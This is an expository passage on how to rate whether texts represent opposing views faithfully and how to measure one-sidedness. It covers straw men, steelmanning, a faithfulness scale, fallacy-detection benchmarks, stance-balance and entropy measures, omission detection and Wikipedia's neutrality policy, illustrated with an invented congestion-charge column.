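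The congestion-charge columnist could make this mistake with the hospital cleaner's objection by writing, "Opponents fear that the hospital will struggle to fill its early shifts." An economist might find this stronger than a complaint about fairness. But if the columnist then showed that the hospital could fill the shifts, readers would think the cleaner's objection had failed, although she would still be paying a charge she couldn't avoid.

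Steelmanning can also leave the person who made the original argument without an answer. Econlib's *Strawmen, Steelmen, and Bad Faith* (2021) describes a talk at which the speaker was discussing an audience member's weak argument when a friend interrupted and told him to address stronger ones. The audience member then seemed to lose interest. The speaker thought the interruption had hurt that person's intellectual growth but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

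Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that we usually care more about whether a claim is true than about who believes it. If a critic's argument is faulty but a repaired version exposes a real problem, we learn nothing by answering only the faulty version. Davis compares repairing an argument to the way programmers routinely improve a colleague's suggestion before using it. He accepts that people sometimes make an argument worse while believing they have improved it, and recommends the ideological Turing test as the remedy.

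Another commenter under Bensinger's post applies the same reasoning to philosophy papers. If one paper criticises another, readers mainly want to know which conclusions are correct, so the critic should notice when a bad argument is close to a good one. A third commenter recalls arguing about free will with a religious person for more than an hour. The other person finally said that the commenter must be right in some sense, because humans have free will and God still knows the future. The real problem, they said, was how the commenter had phrased the point. So a restatement can use very different words from the original and still be acceptable to the person who holds the view.

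Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of text alike. An author replying to a named person should answer what that person said, while an author deciding whether a city should adopt a congestion charge should look for the strongest arguments on both sides, whoever made them. Either author can honestly introduce an improved argument by writing "a stronger objection would be". Writing "opponents say" instead makes a claim about what people believe, which a rater can check.

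### A four-point scale for faithfulness

These distinctions give a four-point scale for any view an author attributes to opponents. The invented examples in the table show how the columnist might have reported the opposition.

| Score | Meaning | Example | Evidence the rater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented or distorted | "Opponents think drivers have a right to poison children." | Opponents' own statements, which don't contain this claim |
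| 2 | Real but weakest | "Opponents complain that the payment app is fiddly." | Proof that opponents say it, and a list of their better arguments |
| 3 | Faithful | "Opponents say the charge falls hardest on low-paid workers who have to drive." | Proof that opponents would accept the wording and consider the argument important |
| 4 | Strongest faithful version | "A hospital cleaner whose shift starts before the first bus can't avoid the charge, and she pays as much as a surgeon." | The same proof as for a 3, and a comparison with the best statements opponents have published |

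A score of 3 corresponds to Rapoport's test, in which the opponent is satisfied with the restatement, and a 4 to Dennett's rule 1. The scale groups straw men with hollow men because a rater often can't tell whether an author has distorted a real argument or made one up, and readers get a false account of the opponents either way.

An iron man also scores 1 if the author attributes it to people who don't hold it, because the scale measures faithfulness rather than generosity. The scale doesn't apply if the author presents the argument as their own.

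The scores don't show how much harm a restatement does. Sophia's change from "amend" to "abandon" scores 1, and a columnist who searches for the silliest real letter and quotes it accurately scores 2, but the letter could easily mislead readers more. A 2 can also be harmless, as Angelina's box turtle shows. This is another reason to record the author's conclusion separately.

Each restated view gets its own score because, in an average, a high score for a faithful restatement could offset a low score for a distorted one. The scores don't show whether the author left out an objection.

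### Scoring the column's two objections

The column's account of the shopkeepers' fear of losing customers sounds fair, but a rater should check what shopkeepers have said before giving it a 3, for example in a traders' association's response to the city's consultation. The account scores 3 if lost customers are among the association's main objections, and 2 if the association mainly complains about delivery costs and mentions customers in passing.

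To decide between a 3 and a 4, the rater has to look for a stronger version of the objection. Suppose the association argues that drivers spend more per visit than people who walk, so losing even a few of them would hurt. The column leaves this out, and its reply that most customers already arrive on foot or by bus doesn't address it. The objection therefore stays at 3. The rater needs to know only that shopkeepers make the argument, not whether drivers spend more.

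The sentence about poisoning children scores 1, but the rater needs evidence for this score too. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that detecting a misrepresentation requires knowing the correct representation, which also applies to any automatic detector. The rater could read the consultation responses, the opposing campaign's leaflets and a few months of letters to the newspaper. If opponents write about low-paid workers and never claim a right to pollute, a 1 is justified.

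No search can prove that nobody holds a view. If the rater found one letter claiming such a right, the score would rise to 2, because someone would have made the argument. It would not rise further, because the column attributes the view to "opponents" in general.

Raters who know nothing about the dispute might still give this sentence a 1 because it sounds absurd. They would probably miss a plausible distortion, such as "opponents want to scrap the charge" when the opponents had only asked to exempt night-shift workers.

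## Detecting misrepresented opponents automatically

The sentence "Opponents want to scrap the congestion charge" is a distortion if they have only asked to exempt night-shift workers, but accurate if they have campaigned for abolition. A program that reads only the column containing this sentence will classify it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* quotes the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, whose rule forbids attacking a standpoint that the other party has not put forward.

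Some detectors run without any record of what the opponent said. *Skeptik* (2025), a framework for combating misinformation in journalism, uses a prompt that gives a language model short definitions of nine fallacies and tells it to list those present in a text. The prompt illustrates the straw man with Person A, who wants stricter gun control, and Person B, who responds that A wants to take away all guns. The distortion is obvious because the example includes both statements, but a newspaper column often contains only a statement like B's. A detector can still find a straw man in a single text when the author quotes an opponent and then misstates the quotation, but many authors never quote the people they criticise.

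The alternative is to give the detector a source to compare with the text. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a language model judges whether a prosecutor's argument uses a particular persuasion technique. When the technique is misrepresentation, the model receives the case evidence as well as the argument. In the prompt's example, a witness saw a man of similar build near a shop. A prosecutor misrepresents this evidence by claiming that the witness identified the defendant inside the shop, but not by arguing that the sighting points to the defendant, which is an inference from an accurate report. By the same standard, a columnist who reports a union's request correctly and then calls it selfish has not misrepresented the union.

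### How well people recognise a distorted view

In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) ran an imitation game with incentives. Supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the 2010 US health care law, described the most common arguments for and against it. They had limited success at imitating their opponents and at telling genuine arguments from imitations. Politically sophisticated participants were better at describing their own side's arguments, but not the other side's. Well-informed raters may therefore misjudge a restatement of a view they don't hold.

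The imitations were also generally less extreme than the genuine arguments. A detector that tests for exaggeration would miss false accounts that make opponents seem more moderate than they are, and it might flag accurate reports of opponents who hold extreme views.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, found more mutual understanding. They recruited 600 people in the UK with opposing views on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism, and asked each for three reasons for each side. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitation, meaning a reason written by someone who opposed the view, passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with the average genuine reason. The pass rate was 54% for both sides on vaccines, between 64% and 66% on Brexit and 71% for both sides on veganism. On a seven-point scale,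 the imitations averaged between 0.03 and 0.75 points below the genuine reasons.

The standard for passing was low for vegans imitating non-vegans. Their pass rate fell from 71% to 32% when raters had to agree or strongly agree with an argument for it to pass, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about arguments from their own side. Brand and colleagues also removed sarcastic and derogatory remarks before the ratings. One participant had called vaccine opponents "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, but raters saw only a first-person statement of that belief. Columns are not edited this way, and columnists, unlike these participants, are trying to win an argument.

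The two studies are easier to reconcile because they measured different things. Yeomans used language-processing algorithms to compare imitations with real arguments, while Brand and colleagues measured whether opponents agreed with the imitations. Opponents can agree with a reason that few of them would have thought of giving.

Annotators who look for straw men in single texts find few of them. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) describes FAINA, a dataset of Italian tweets for which two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 posts on migration, climate change and public health. Only 109 of their 11,064 annotations were straw men, or about one for every 26 posts an annotator read. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.557 on straw men, compared with 0.545 on all fallacies. The annotators discussed their differences and corrected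 their mistakes after every round, so two people working independently would probably agree less.

People who know the subject still disagree about what counts as a straw man. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "X rather than Y" in papers on natural language processing. Four coders, all researchers in the field, read 121 short passages and judged whether Y was a straw man, defined as something no competent author would seriously adopt or defend. The share of straw men ranged from 6% for one coder to 37% for another, excluding passages on which the coder gave no verdict. Language models agreed with the coders no better than the coders agreed with one another. The coders saw only the passages, so they had to decide from memory what competent authors defend.

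### What fallacy benchmarks measure

Fallacy benchmarks are collections of labelled texts used to test fallacy detectors. *ArgBench* (2026) reports scores between 0.21 and 0.51 for language models on a general collection of fallacies, and between 0.03 and 0.13 on US presidential debates. Each score covers all the fallacy types in a collection, so neither range shows how well the models detect straw men.

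In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report separate results for straw men, but their benchmark, LoFa, tests whether models fall for fallacies. They asked each model factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If the model answered correctly and didn't accept a false claim stated without an argument ("silicon"), they presented up to three fallacious arguments for that claim. A model counted as resisting if it never switched to the wrong answer.

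Straw men misled all six models more often than the average fallacy did. GPT-4 resisted 78% of the straw man attacks, compared with 84% across all ten types of fallacy, and the largest Llama 3.1 model resisted 57%, compared with 77%. When Shen and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step, its resistance to straw men rose by 13 percentage points on one of the four sets of questions. Although these models are several generations old, the results are a reason to make a language-model judge write out its comparison before it gives a verdict, since a persuasive column could sway the judge too. However, having learned the right answer about the Earth's crust can help a model resist a fallacy, and a judge may have no such knowledge of what a local union told the council.

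A fallacy often has the same form as a sound argument. For example, citing a climatologist on climate change is reasonable and citing a talk-show host is not, although both are appeals to authority. To test whether a detector can tell them apart, a benchmark needs sound arguments in the same forms as its fallacies. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), two annotators checked 183 of the "valid" examples in four benchmarks and found only three such arguments. The rest were arguments in other forms or weren't arguments at all. A detector could therefore treat every appeal to authority as a fallacy and still get a good score.

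To test whether detectors do this, Singh and colleagues took fallacious news comments from the CoCoLoFa benchmark. For each comment, they had a language model write a sound argument on the same topic in the same form. They then ran a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa.

| Arguments that the classifier should not flag | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own valid examples | 16.6% |
| New sound arguments in the form of a fallacy | 58.9% |
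| 53 of the new arguments that human annotators confirmed as valid | 56.6% |

With only 53 arguments in the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 70%.

The new arguments might have been harder for another reason, such as their polished style. Singh and colleagues checked this with a second set, written in the same way and on the same topics but in the form of a different fallacy. The classifier followed the form, labeling 85.9% of these arguments as the fallacy whose form they used and only 0.4% as the original fallacy. It also flagged 7 of 13 sound arguments of this kind written by real people, compared with 21 of 110 genuine arguments in other forms.

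Three language models not trained on the benchmark also tended to label arguments by their form, but their overall error rates were less consistent. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24% of the benchmark's valid examples and 38% of the new sound arguments, while Qwen3.6-27B flagged about 33% of both. When the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not for the type of fallacy, all three models flagged the new arguments less often than the benchmark's examples. The exact error rates therefore depend heavily on the prompt, and Singh and colleagues don't offer theirs as estimates for detectors in everyday use.

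Straw man is not one of the eight fallacies in the study, so extending the result to it is an inference. But in both a straw man and a fair refutation, the author reports an opposing view and then attacks it. A detector that had learned this form would flag the congestion-charge column's passage on shops, where the author states the objection fairly and answers it. In a large collection of documents, it would penalise authors who engage with their opponents and pass those who never mention them. A benchmark for straw men should therefore include many faithful restatements followed by criticism, along with the opponents' own words.

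### Comparing a restatement with its source

A reference-based check has four steps.

1. **Extract each attributed view.** Record the author's wording, whom the author says holds the view, and any qualifier such as "most" or "some". Leave out objections that the author raises in their own name.
2. **Retrieve statements by people who hold the view.** Use first-hand sources from before the document's publication, such as speeches, campaign leaflets and consultation responses. Keep the surrounding paragraphs. As Macagno and Walton (2017) explain in *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation*, a writer can distort a position by taking a statement out of context as well as by misquoting or misreporting it.
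3. **Compare scope, strength and reasons.** Scope is the range of people and cases that the claim covers. Strength is how far the claim goes and how certain its holders are. The reasons are what they give in support of it.
4. **Grade the restatement.** Use the four-point scale for faithfulness, and quote the statement that decided the grade. Add a "cannot tell" option for views on which the search found nothing relevant.

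The judge also needs an instruction not to reward iron men. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) includes a suitable one in a prompt for comparing two reconstructions of an argument. The judge must choose the one closer to the original, including its gaps and fallacies, and must not reward repairs to the logic.

### The check applied to the column

Suppose the judge is checking the column's claim that opponents believe in a "right to poison children", and the search finds two statements in the responses to the city's consultation. The hospital workers' union wrote, "Cleaners who start at five have no bus. Exempt them until there is one." A drivers' group wrote, "We want cleaner air too, but a flat charge takes the largest share of pay from those who earn least."

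| | The column's version | The opponents' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All drivers | Cleaners on early shifts; low earners |
| Strength | A right to pollute, whatever the harm | A temporary exemption; an objection to a flat charge |
| Reasons | None | No early buses; the cost to people on low pay |

The column's version differs from both statements on all three points, so the earlier score of 1 stands. The drivers' group also wrote that it wants cleaner air, which contradicts the view the column attributes to opponents.

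This sentence is absurd enough to get a 1 without any evidence. A harder test keeps the document the same and changes the retrieved statements. "Opponents want to scrap the charge" should pass when the judge receives a leaflet calling for abolition, and score 1 when it receives only the union's request for an exemption. If the grade stays the same, the judge isn't using the statements.

### Where the comparison fails

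Sometimes there is no identifiable opponent. If a columnist writes "some people think clean air is a luxury", there is no particular group to search for. A wide enough search would probably find somebody who has said it, but that wouldn't show that the columnist had them in mind. "Cannot tell" is the right grade here, but authors could avoid low grades by never naming anyone, so anyone who reports the grades should also report how many views the judge could not check.

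Grading is also difficult when opponents disagree with each other. Suppose the drivers' group later calls for abolition while the union still wants only an exemption. "Opponents want to scrap the charge" would then be true of the group but not the union. Comparing the sentence with each organisation's position separately will reveal the split, and the author could fix the sentence by naming the group. But if the text just says "opponents", the grade depends on which organisation better represents the opposition, and the retrieved statements may not show which one does.

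Poor retrieval can cause errors in both directions. If the search returns articles in which supporters of the charge describe its opponents, a straw man may match the retrieved text perfectly. If the search misses the only leaflet that made a claim, an author who reported that claim accurately gets a 1. Asking a language model to recall what opponents think doesn't solve this, because the judge would then be comparing the author's restatement with the model's.

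A stricter rule is to give a 1 only when a retrieved statement conflicts with the author's version, as the remark about cleaner air from the drivers' group does. The prompt for judging prosecutors similarly counts only distortions of items in the evidence. Under the stricter rule, honest authors don't get a 1 just because the search missed a statement that supports their version. But an author who invents a view on a point that no opponent has discussed will get "cannot tell" instead of a 1.

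A weak man, such as the real letter from the driver with thirty years' experience, can pass every comparison of scope, strength and reasons. The search should therefore also list the opponents' reasons and count the people or organisations that give each one. If 40 consultation responses mention low-paid workers and one mentions habit, a columnist who answers only the letter has skipped the main objection, and the restatement should score 2.

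But the most common reason isn't always the strongest. An author could answer the most common objection to the charge and ignore a stronger one that only a transport economist had raised. To catch that, somebody who understands the dispute has to rank the reasons by strength.

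## Measuring how one-sided a document is

An author who restates objections faithfully can still be one-sided by giving them little room or leaving some out. Researchers measure this by counting arguments, sources, words or missing facts. Much of their vocabulary comes from studies of election news.

D'Alessio and Allen (2000), in *Media bias in presidential elections*, combined 59 studies of presidential campaigns since 1948 and divided bias into three types:

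- **Gatekeeping bias:** editors prefer stories from one party.
- **Coverage bias:** one party gets more space or airtime than the other.
- **Statement bias:** the coverage is more favourable to one party.

They found no significant bias in newspapers as a whole and virtually none in newsmagazines. Television network news had small coverage and statement biases that probably didn't matter much. But papers that lean in opposite directions can cancel out in an industry-wide average, so the result doesn't show that individual articles were balanced.

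Each type of bias has a counterpart within a single document. An author chooses which opposing arguments to mention, how much space to give them and how favourably to describe them. The choice of what to mention is the hardest to measure, because a columnist doesn't list the objections left out of the column. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) points out the same problem in news, where there is no information about the stories that editors reject. Parry-Jones (2026), in *Does Welsh media need a review?*, studied only statement bias, partly because gatekeeping and coverage are hard to measure with a single outlet.

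### Counting arguments

Palomino and colleagues write the stance balance of a text X as:

δ(X) = | arguments for − arguments against |

For the congestion-charge column, δ = |6 − 2| = 4. A second formula compares two texts:

Δ(X, Y) = | δ(X) − δ(Y) |

Suppose a rival columnist gives seven arguments against the charge and one for it. That column has a δ of 6, so it is more one-sided than the first, and Δ is 2. If the rival had given six against and two for, Δ would be zero, because the formula ignores direction. Finding out which way a whole collection leans requires keeping the plus or minus sign.

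The comparison works only for texts with the same number of arguments. A short column with four arguments for the charge and none against also has a δ of 4. Dividing δ by the number of arguments gives 0.5 for the original column and 1 for the short one.

### Whether readers notice an imbalance

Palomino and colleagues also tested whether people can see differences in stance balance. They built 40 pairs of texts from arguments on a debate website, with four arguments of two or three sentences in each text. All the arguments in a pair dealt with the same aspect of the topic, so a missing aspect couldn't influence the answers. The study involved 571 crowd workers and collected 720 judgments of which text was more biased, or whether both were equally biased.

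The workers answered with three levels of help. One group started with no help and got more as they went. The other group first read an explanation of stance balance and passed a test on labelling arguments, then started with the most help and ended with none.

| Help | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Workers first said which text had more arguments for and which had more against | 0.55 | 0.67 |
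| Workers first labelled every argument, which then appeared in a colour for its side | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Overall average | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Guessing among three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so untrained workers without help did little better than chance. They were right only about half the time even when one text was entirely one-sided and the other evenly split. The advantage of training is harder to interpret because the trained group had also practised on the easier versions before reaching the hardest one.

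Much of the difficulty was in working out which side each argument supported. Workers who labelled more than 70% of arguments correctly judged the pairs correctly 59% of the time without training and 67% with it. Less accurate labellers did so 31% of the time without training and 42% with it. The workers' level of education made no difference. Raters should therefore label which side each argument supports before they judge the balance.

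Palomino and colleagues argue for asking which of two texts is more one-sided, because readers disagree about where bias begins. In a 2018 British poll described in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), 22% of respondents thought the BBC had a left-wing bias and 18% a right-wing one. Among left-wing respondents, 41% saw a right-wing bias, while 50% of right-wing respondents saw a left-wing one. Two people who disagree about whether a column is biased may still agree that it is more one-sided than another, and combining many such comparisons produces a ranking.

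The study had no group that rated single texts, so it doesn't show that comparing texts is more reliable than rating them one at a time. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the texts is fair, because the fairest column in a very partisan collection could still be badly one-sided.

### Counting sources and quotations

Reporters usually present a dispute through other people's words, so researchers count quotations and sources as well as arguments. The simplest measure is the share of sentences that are quoted. In *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), this share was nearly three times as high in mainstream articles as in propagandist ones. The study's program recognised quotations by the punctuation common in the French press, so it didn't record who was speaking. A report that quotes five supporters of a congestion charge could score the same as one that quotes supporters and opponents equally.

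In *You're Not Gonna Believe This*, Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025) used a language model to find factual claims in about 476,000 CNN and Fox News articles, check whether the writer attributed each claim to a source, and identify the kind of source. CNN was more likely to cite officials, experts and expert documents. Fox relied more on other news reports and direct evidence such as photographs, and used more direct quotations.

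Outlets that cover different stories need different sources, so Mor-Lan and colleagues compared articles with similar headlines published on the same day. They checked 100 closely matched pairs by hand, and in every pair both articles covered the same event. The matching affected one finding. In the matched articles, CNN attributed factual claims to sources more often than Fox did, but in articles with no close match, it did so less often.

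To measure balance, a rater must record each source's position as well as its type, because the type doesn't show which side the source supports. Suppose a report on a congestion charge quotes the mayor, a transport professor and a cyclist in favour, and a shopkeeper against. It has a good mix of officials, experts and ordinary people, but three of its four sources support the charge.

### Measuring space

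Coverage can also mean the amount of attention a side gets. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) gives article length and television time as examples. *More Voices Than Ever?* (2011) instead counts how often news outlets and blogs mention each US legislator, because it treats unequal attention as a bias regardless of tone.

In an argumentative text, the result depends on whose words count as whose. The eight arguments in the congestion-charge column, with the reply to the shopkeepers, come to 102 words. The opponents' share of them ranges from a quarter to a half:

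| What counts as the opponents' space | Opponents' words | Author's words | Opponents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objections and the author's reply | 51 | 51 | 50% |
| Both objections, without the reply | 33 | 69 | 32% |
| Only the shopkeepers' objection (the straw man left out of the total) | 24 | 69 | 26% |

It makes more sense to count replies to objections as the author's own words than as space given to opponents. Otherwise, an author would seem more generous the longer they spent refuting an objection. The straw man should at least be counted separately, since its nine words don't present the opponents' case.

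### Why omissions need a comparison set

Any text leaves out almost everything that could be said about its subject. A missing fact matters only if readers had reason to expect it, and if other texts on the same subject include the fact, that is good evidence that they did. Suppose an article reports that 22% of people in the British poll thought the BBC leaned left, but leaves out the 18% who thought it leaned right. The article is accurate, and nobody could detect the omission without seeing the poll or another report of it.

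Raters also need to know which kind of omission to look for. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to sort omissions in samples of English and Chinese news articles into eight types, including missing background, comparison figures and consequences. The meaning of "omission" can also vary. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes one definition of "context bias" about leaving out important facts and another about giving an opposing side little space or weaker paraphrases.

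Some earlier research tried to detect extremely one-sided news, known as hyperpartisan news, from writing style. Palomino and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Potthast and others and a 2019 shared task with more than 40 submissions, and note that this approach targets only extreme cases. A style detector may catch a furious article that leaves out opposing arguments, but it has far fewer cues to use when an article leaves out the same arguments in a calm, neutral tone.

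*You Are What You Read* (Trivedi, Mahor and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in 448 Hindi political news articles. Variety of vocabulary didn't differ significantly between articles that annotators had marked for omission and the other articles, and only clickbait stood out. Other features of style might still help.

The annotators in that study agreed well on omission (kappa = 0.79), but Trivedi and colleagues say that judging it often requires knowledge of the event from outside the article. High agreement doesn't show that the annotators had this knowledge, because three people who follow the same news could all miss the same omission.

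Jähde, Weber and Buchkremer (2025), in *Unraveling Media Perspectives*, argue that news has no neutral point from which to measure bias, so they compare how different newspapers treat the same topic over the same period.

### Comparing reports of the same event

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) describes BASIL, a dataset of 100 sets of three articles. Each set covers one event as reported by Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators marked 1,727 biased passages. In 28% of them, the bias lay in the wording. The other 72% contained what Fan and colleagues call informational bias, meaning tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of a person or group.

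In one example, Democratic presidential candidates had called for the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Fox added that several of them were also using petitions to gather supporters' email addresses. This would be an ordinary detail in an article about campaigning, but here it suggests that the candidates were being opportunistic.

When BASIL's annotators disagreed about whether a detail was relevant, they checked the other two articles. If another outlet had included it, they usually treated it as relevant. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, the F1 score for overlap between the passages two annotators marked as informational bias was only 0.34. BERT, an early language model, reached an F1 of 0.43 at identifying sentences with informational bias when reading one sentence at a time. *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational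 Bias Detection* (2022) reports much better results on BASIL from a model that also used context outside the sentence.

BASIL's labels mark what an outlet added. *All Things Considered* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined both inclusion and omission by comparing the events in different reports of the same story. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Post* both quoted President Biden's remark that people couldn't buy a cannon when the Second Amendment was passed. Only the *New York Post* added that fact-checkers had repeatedly called the claim false, so someone who read only the *Washington Post* article would not know that anything was missing.

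Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an article leaned left or right. Its F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.88 when its input included other reports of the same story. On a smaller test set of 50 articles, the gain was larger, from 0.46 to 0.84. But every story in that set had one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, so the task was easier for a model given both, which may explain part of the gain.

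Finding the events that slanted an article was much harder. The best model reached an F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for random guessing, and the two human annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.43. Comparing reports can therefore help a program detect which way an article leans, but it doesn't reliably show an editor what to add.

### From retrieved articles to a list of omissions

Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *What's in the News?*, describe a fuller pipeline called COSS, for bias by commission, omission and source selection:

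1. **Retrieve** articles about the same event from a large news database, using a search query or a starting article and a range of dates.
2. **Align** the articles by finding paragraphs that convey the same message, even in different words.
3. **Label** the political leaning of each paragraph. The outlet's usual leaning provides a first label, which a classifier then checks.
4. **Link** matching paragraphs in a graph that runs from earlier articles to later ones.
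5. **Look for patterns**, such as parts of an earlier article that later articles left out.

COSS is a proposal, and Zhukova and colleagues give no test results. An invented example shows how the last step might work. Five newspapers report that a city council has approved a congestion charge, and an editor wants to know what one of them left out.

| Fact | Other reports that include it | Report under review |
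|---|---|---|
| The vote was 31 to 24 | 4 of 4 | Included |
| The fees will pay for new bus routes | 3 of 4 | Included |
| The hospital workers' union asked for an exemption | 4 of 4 | Left out |
| One councillor arrived late | 1 of 4 | Left out |

The union's request is the omission worth investigating. The late councillor is a detail that most reporters reasonably ignored.

The gatekeeping score in *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (Hoxha and Qirici, 2026) can express the difference. It is 1 minus the share of news sources that covered an event. Applied to single facts across all five reports, the score is 0.2 for the union's request (1 − 4/5) and 0.8 for the late councillor (1 − 1/5). A lower score means that leaving the fact out is more unusual.

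A high score does not prove that anyone suppressed a story. In Hoxha and Qirici's Albanian data, even the event with the most articles scored 0.83, because only 21 of 124 sources covered it. Most outlets skip most events, and some publish only a handful of articles.

The comparison can also mislead because, as Zhukova and colleagues note, journalists often rely on the same source or reuse other reports. Four newspapers may include a fact only because it was in the council's press release, and all five may leave out the hospital cleaner because the press release did. The comparison set should therefore include material from outside the press, such as responses to the council's consultation. For an opinion column, it should also include columns by people on the other side.

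*NewsLens* (Bose, 2026) asks a language model what an article leaves out, so it needs no comparison set. It uses five prompts, which Bose calls agents: one checks facts, one reads the article from a progressive viewpoint, one reads it from a conservative viewpoint, one looks for propaganda techniques, and one combines the results. The output lists what each political reading misses and what both miss. For an Indian article about military strikes in Kashmir, what both missed included independent verification of the casualty figures.

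The lists may give an editor useful questions to ask, but Bose didn't check them against other reports. The system also cut each article off after 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, so it could list as missing something the author mentioned later.

The scores were also unstable. One of them measures how few words the progressive and conservative readings share. For an Al Jazeera article on Kashmir, it was 0.86 with one model and 0.22 with another. When Bose removed the propaganda prompt, the second model's score rose from 0.22 to 0.86, although neither political reading is supposed to use that prompt's output. Chance variation between runs is a likely explanation. With only 15 articles, Bose found no significant differences between progressive, centrist and conservative outlets.

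### Weak arguments and hostile quotations

Counting arguments gives each one equal weight. Suppose the congestion-charge columnist adds four objections: the signs are ugly, the payment app is fiddly, the scheme has a silly name and the launch falls on a holiday. The column now has six arguments on each side and a perfect δ of zero, but it still omits the hospital cleaner's complaint. Another columnist might give six minor reasons for the charge and discuss one objection, the cleaner's complaint, at length. That column would have a δ of 5, even though its readers learn the best reason to oppose the charge.

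The count also depends on how finely a rater divides the text. A rater could count "Cleaner air would help children and older people" as one argument or two.

Raters could give stronger arguments more weight, but people often disagree about which arguments are stronger, so the weights would add error. A simpler check is to list the opponents' main objections from the comparison set and record which of them appear in the text. The column with four trivial additions would then get no credit for them.

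Long quotations cause a similar problem for measures of sources and space. Suppose the columnist prints 200 words of an angry motorist's letter, spelling mistakes included, and adds only "I rest my case." The share of quoted sentences goes up and opponents get more words than the columnist, even though the letter is there for readers to laugh at.

Quotations can also express the author's own opinion. In BASIL, 48.7% of the informational bias was inside quotations, which Fan and colleagues see as a way for outlets to express their views through other people. A rater should record which side each quotation helps, and use the four-point faithfulness scale to separate fair accounts of the opposition from weak or distorted ones before adding up the space given to each side.

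### Issues with more than two sides

Measuring one-sidedness as the difference between "for" and "against" doesn't work when there are several positions. In the congestion-charge dispute, some people want to charge every driver, some want to exempt shift workers, some would ban cars from the centre and some want no charge at all. Those who want an exemption aren't simply for or against the charge.

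Entropy measures how evenly a text's arguments are spread over such positions. If pᵢ is the share of arguments for position i, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when everything falls into one group and highest when all groups are the same size, as *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) explains for groups of AI agents. With four positions, the maximum is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Positions with no arguments add nothing to the sum. The table compares four invented columns, each with eight arguments.

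| Column | Charge everyone | Exempt shift workers | Ban cars | No charge | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 2.3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The entropy of column C is (5/8 × 0.68) + 3 × (1/8 × 3) = 1.55. A rater who counted only the two extremes would consider column B perfectly balanced, but its entropy is half the maximum because its author ignores two of the four positions.

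The last column of the table gives the "effective number" of positions, which may be easier to explain to an editor. It is 1 divided by the sum of the positions' squared shares. Column C mentions all four positions, but its arguments are about as concentrated as if it had covered 2.3 positions equally. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) uses a similar measure for how widely search systems distribute attention across news outlets.

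Neither measure shows which position the author favours. If five of column C's arguments had been for banning cars, the scores would be the same. Equal shares also get the highest score even when one position has hardly any support, so a rater needs a separate standard for how much space each view deserves.

The result also depends on the list of positions. If a rater split "exempt shift workers" into "exempt hospital staff" and "exempt all night workers", and assigned one of column D's arguments to each, the entropy would rise from 2 to 2.25 bits without any change to the text. Raters should therefore agree on a list before they read the documents and use it for every document they compare.

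## Wikipedia's neutrality rule and the idea of due weight

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have the most developed working standard for how much room each view should get. Their neutral point of view policy (NPOV) requires articles to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic, "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". A reliable source has a reputation for checking facts and getting them right. Editors can't set the policy aside, even by consensus.

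In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) divide the policy into tone, which concerns wording, and due weight, which means attention in proportion to prominence. Due weight is often much harder to assess. Johnson and colleagues also stress that editors aim for an impartial summary, which can still be critical. A neutral article about a politician will be critical if nearly all the reliable sources are.

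### What the policy requires

The invented sentences below show how the main rules would apply to an encyclopedia article on the congestion charge.

| Rule | Breaks it | Follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't state opinions as facts | "The charge is unfair." | "The drivers' group calls the charge unfair." |
| Don't state seriously contested claims as facts | "The charge has ruined small shops." | "Traders reported lower sales, but the city's study found no change." |
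| Don't state facts as opinions | "According to the council, the charge began in May." | "The charge began in May." |
| Avoid loaded words | "The union claimed that cleaners have no early bus." | "The union said that cleaners have no early bus." |
| Show how much support each view has | "One economist expects less traffic, but another disagrees." | "Most studies found less traffic. One found no change." |

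Writers trying hard to be fair can easily break the third rule. Attributing a fact to somebody suggests that others dispute it, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round."

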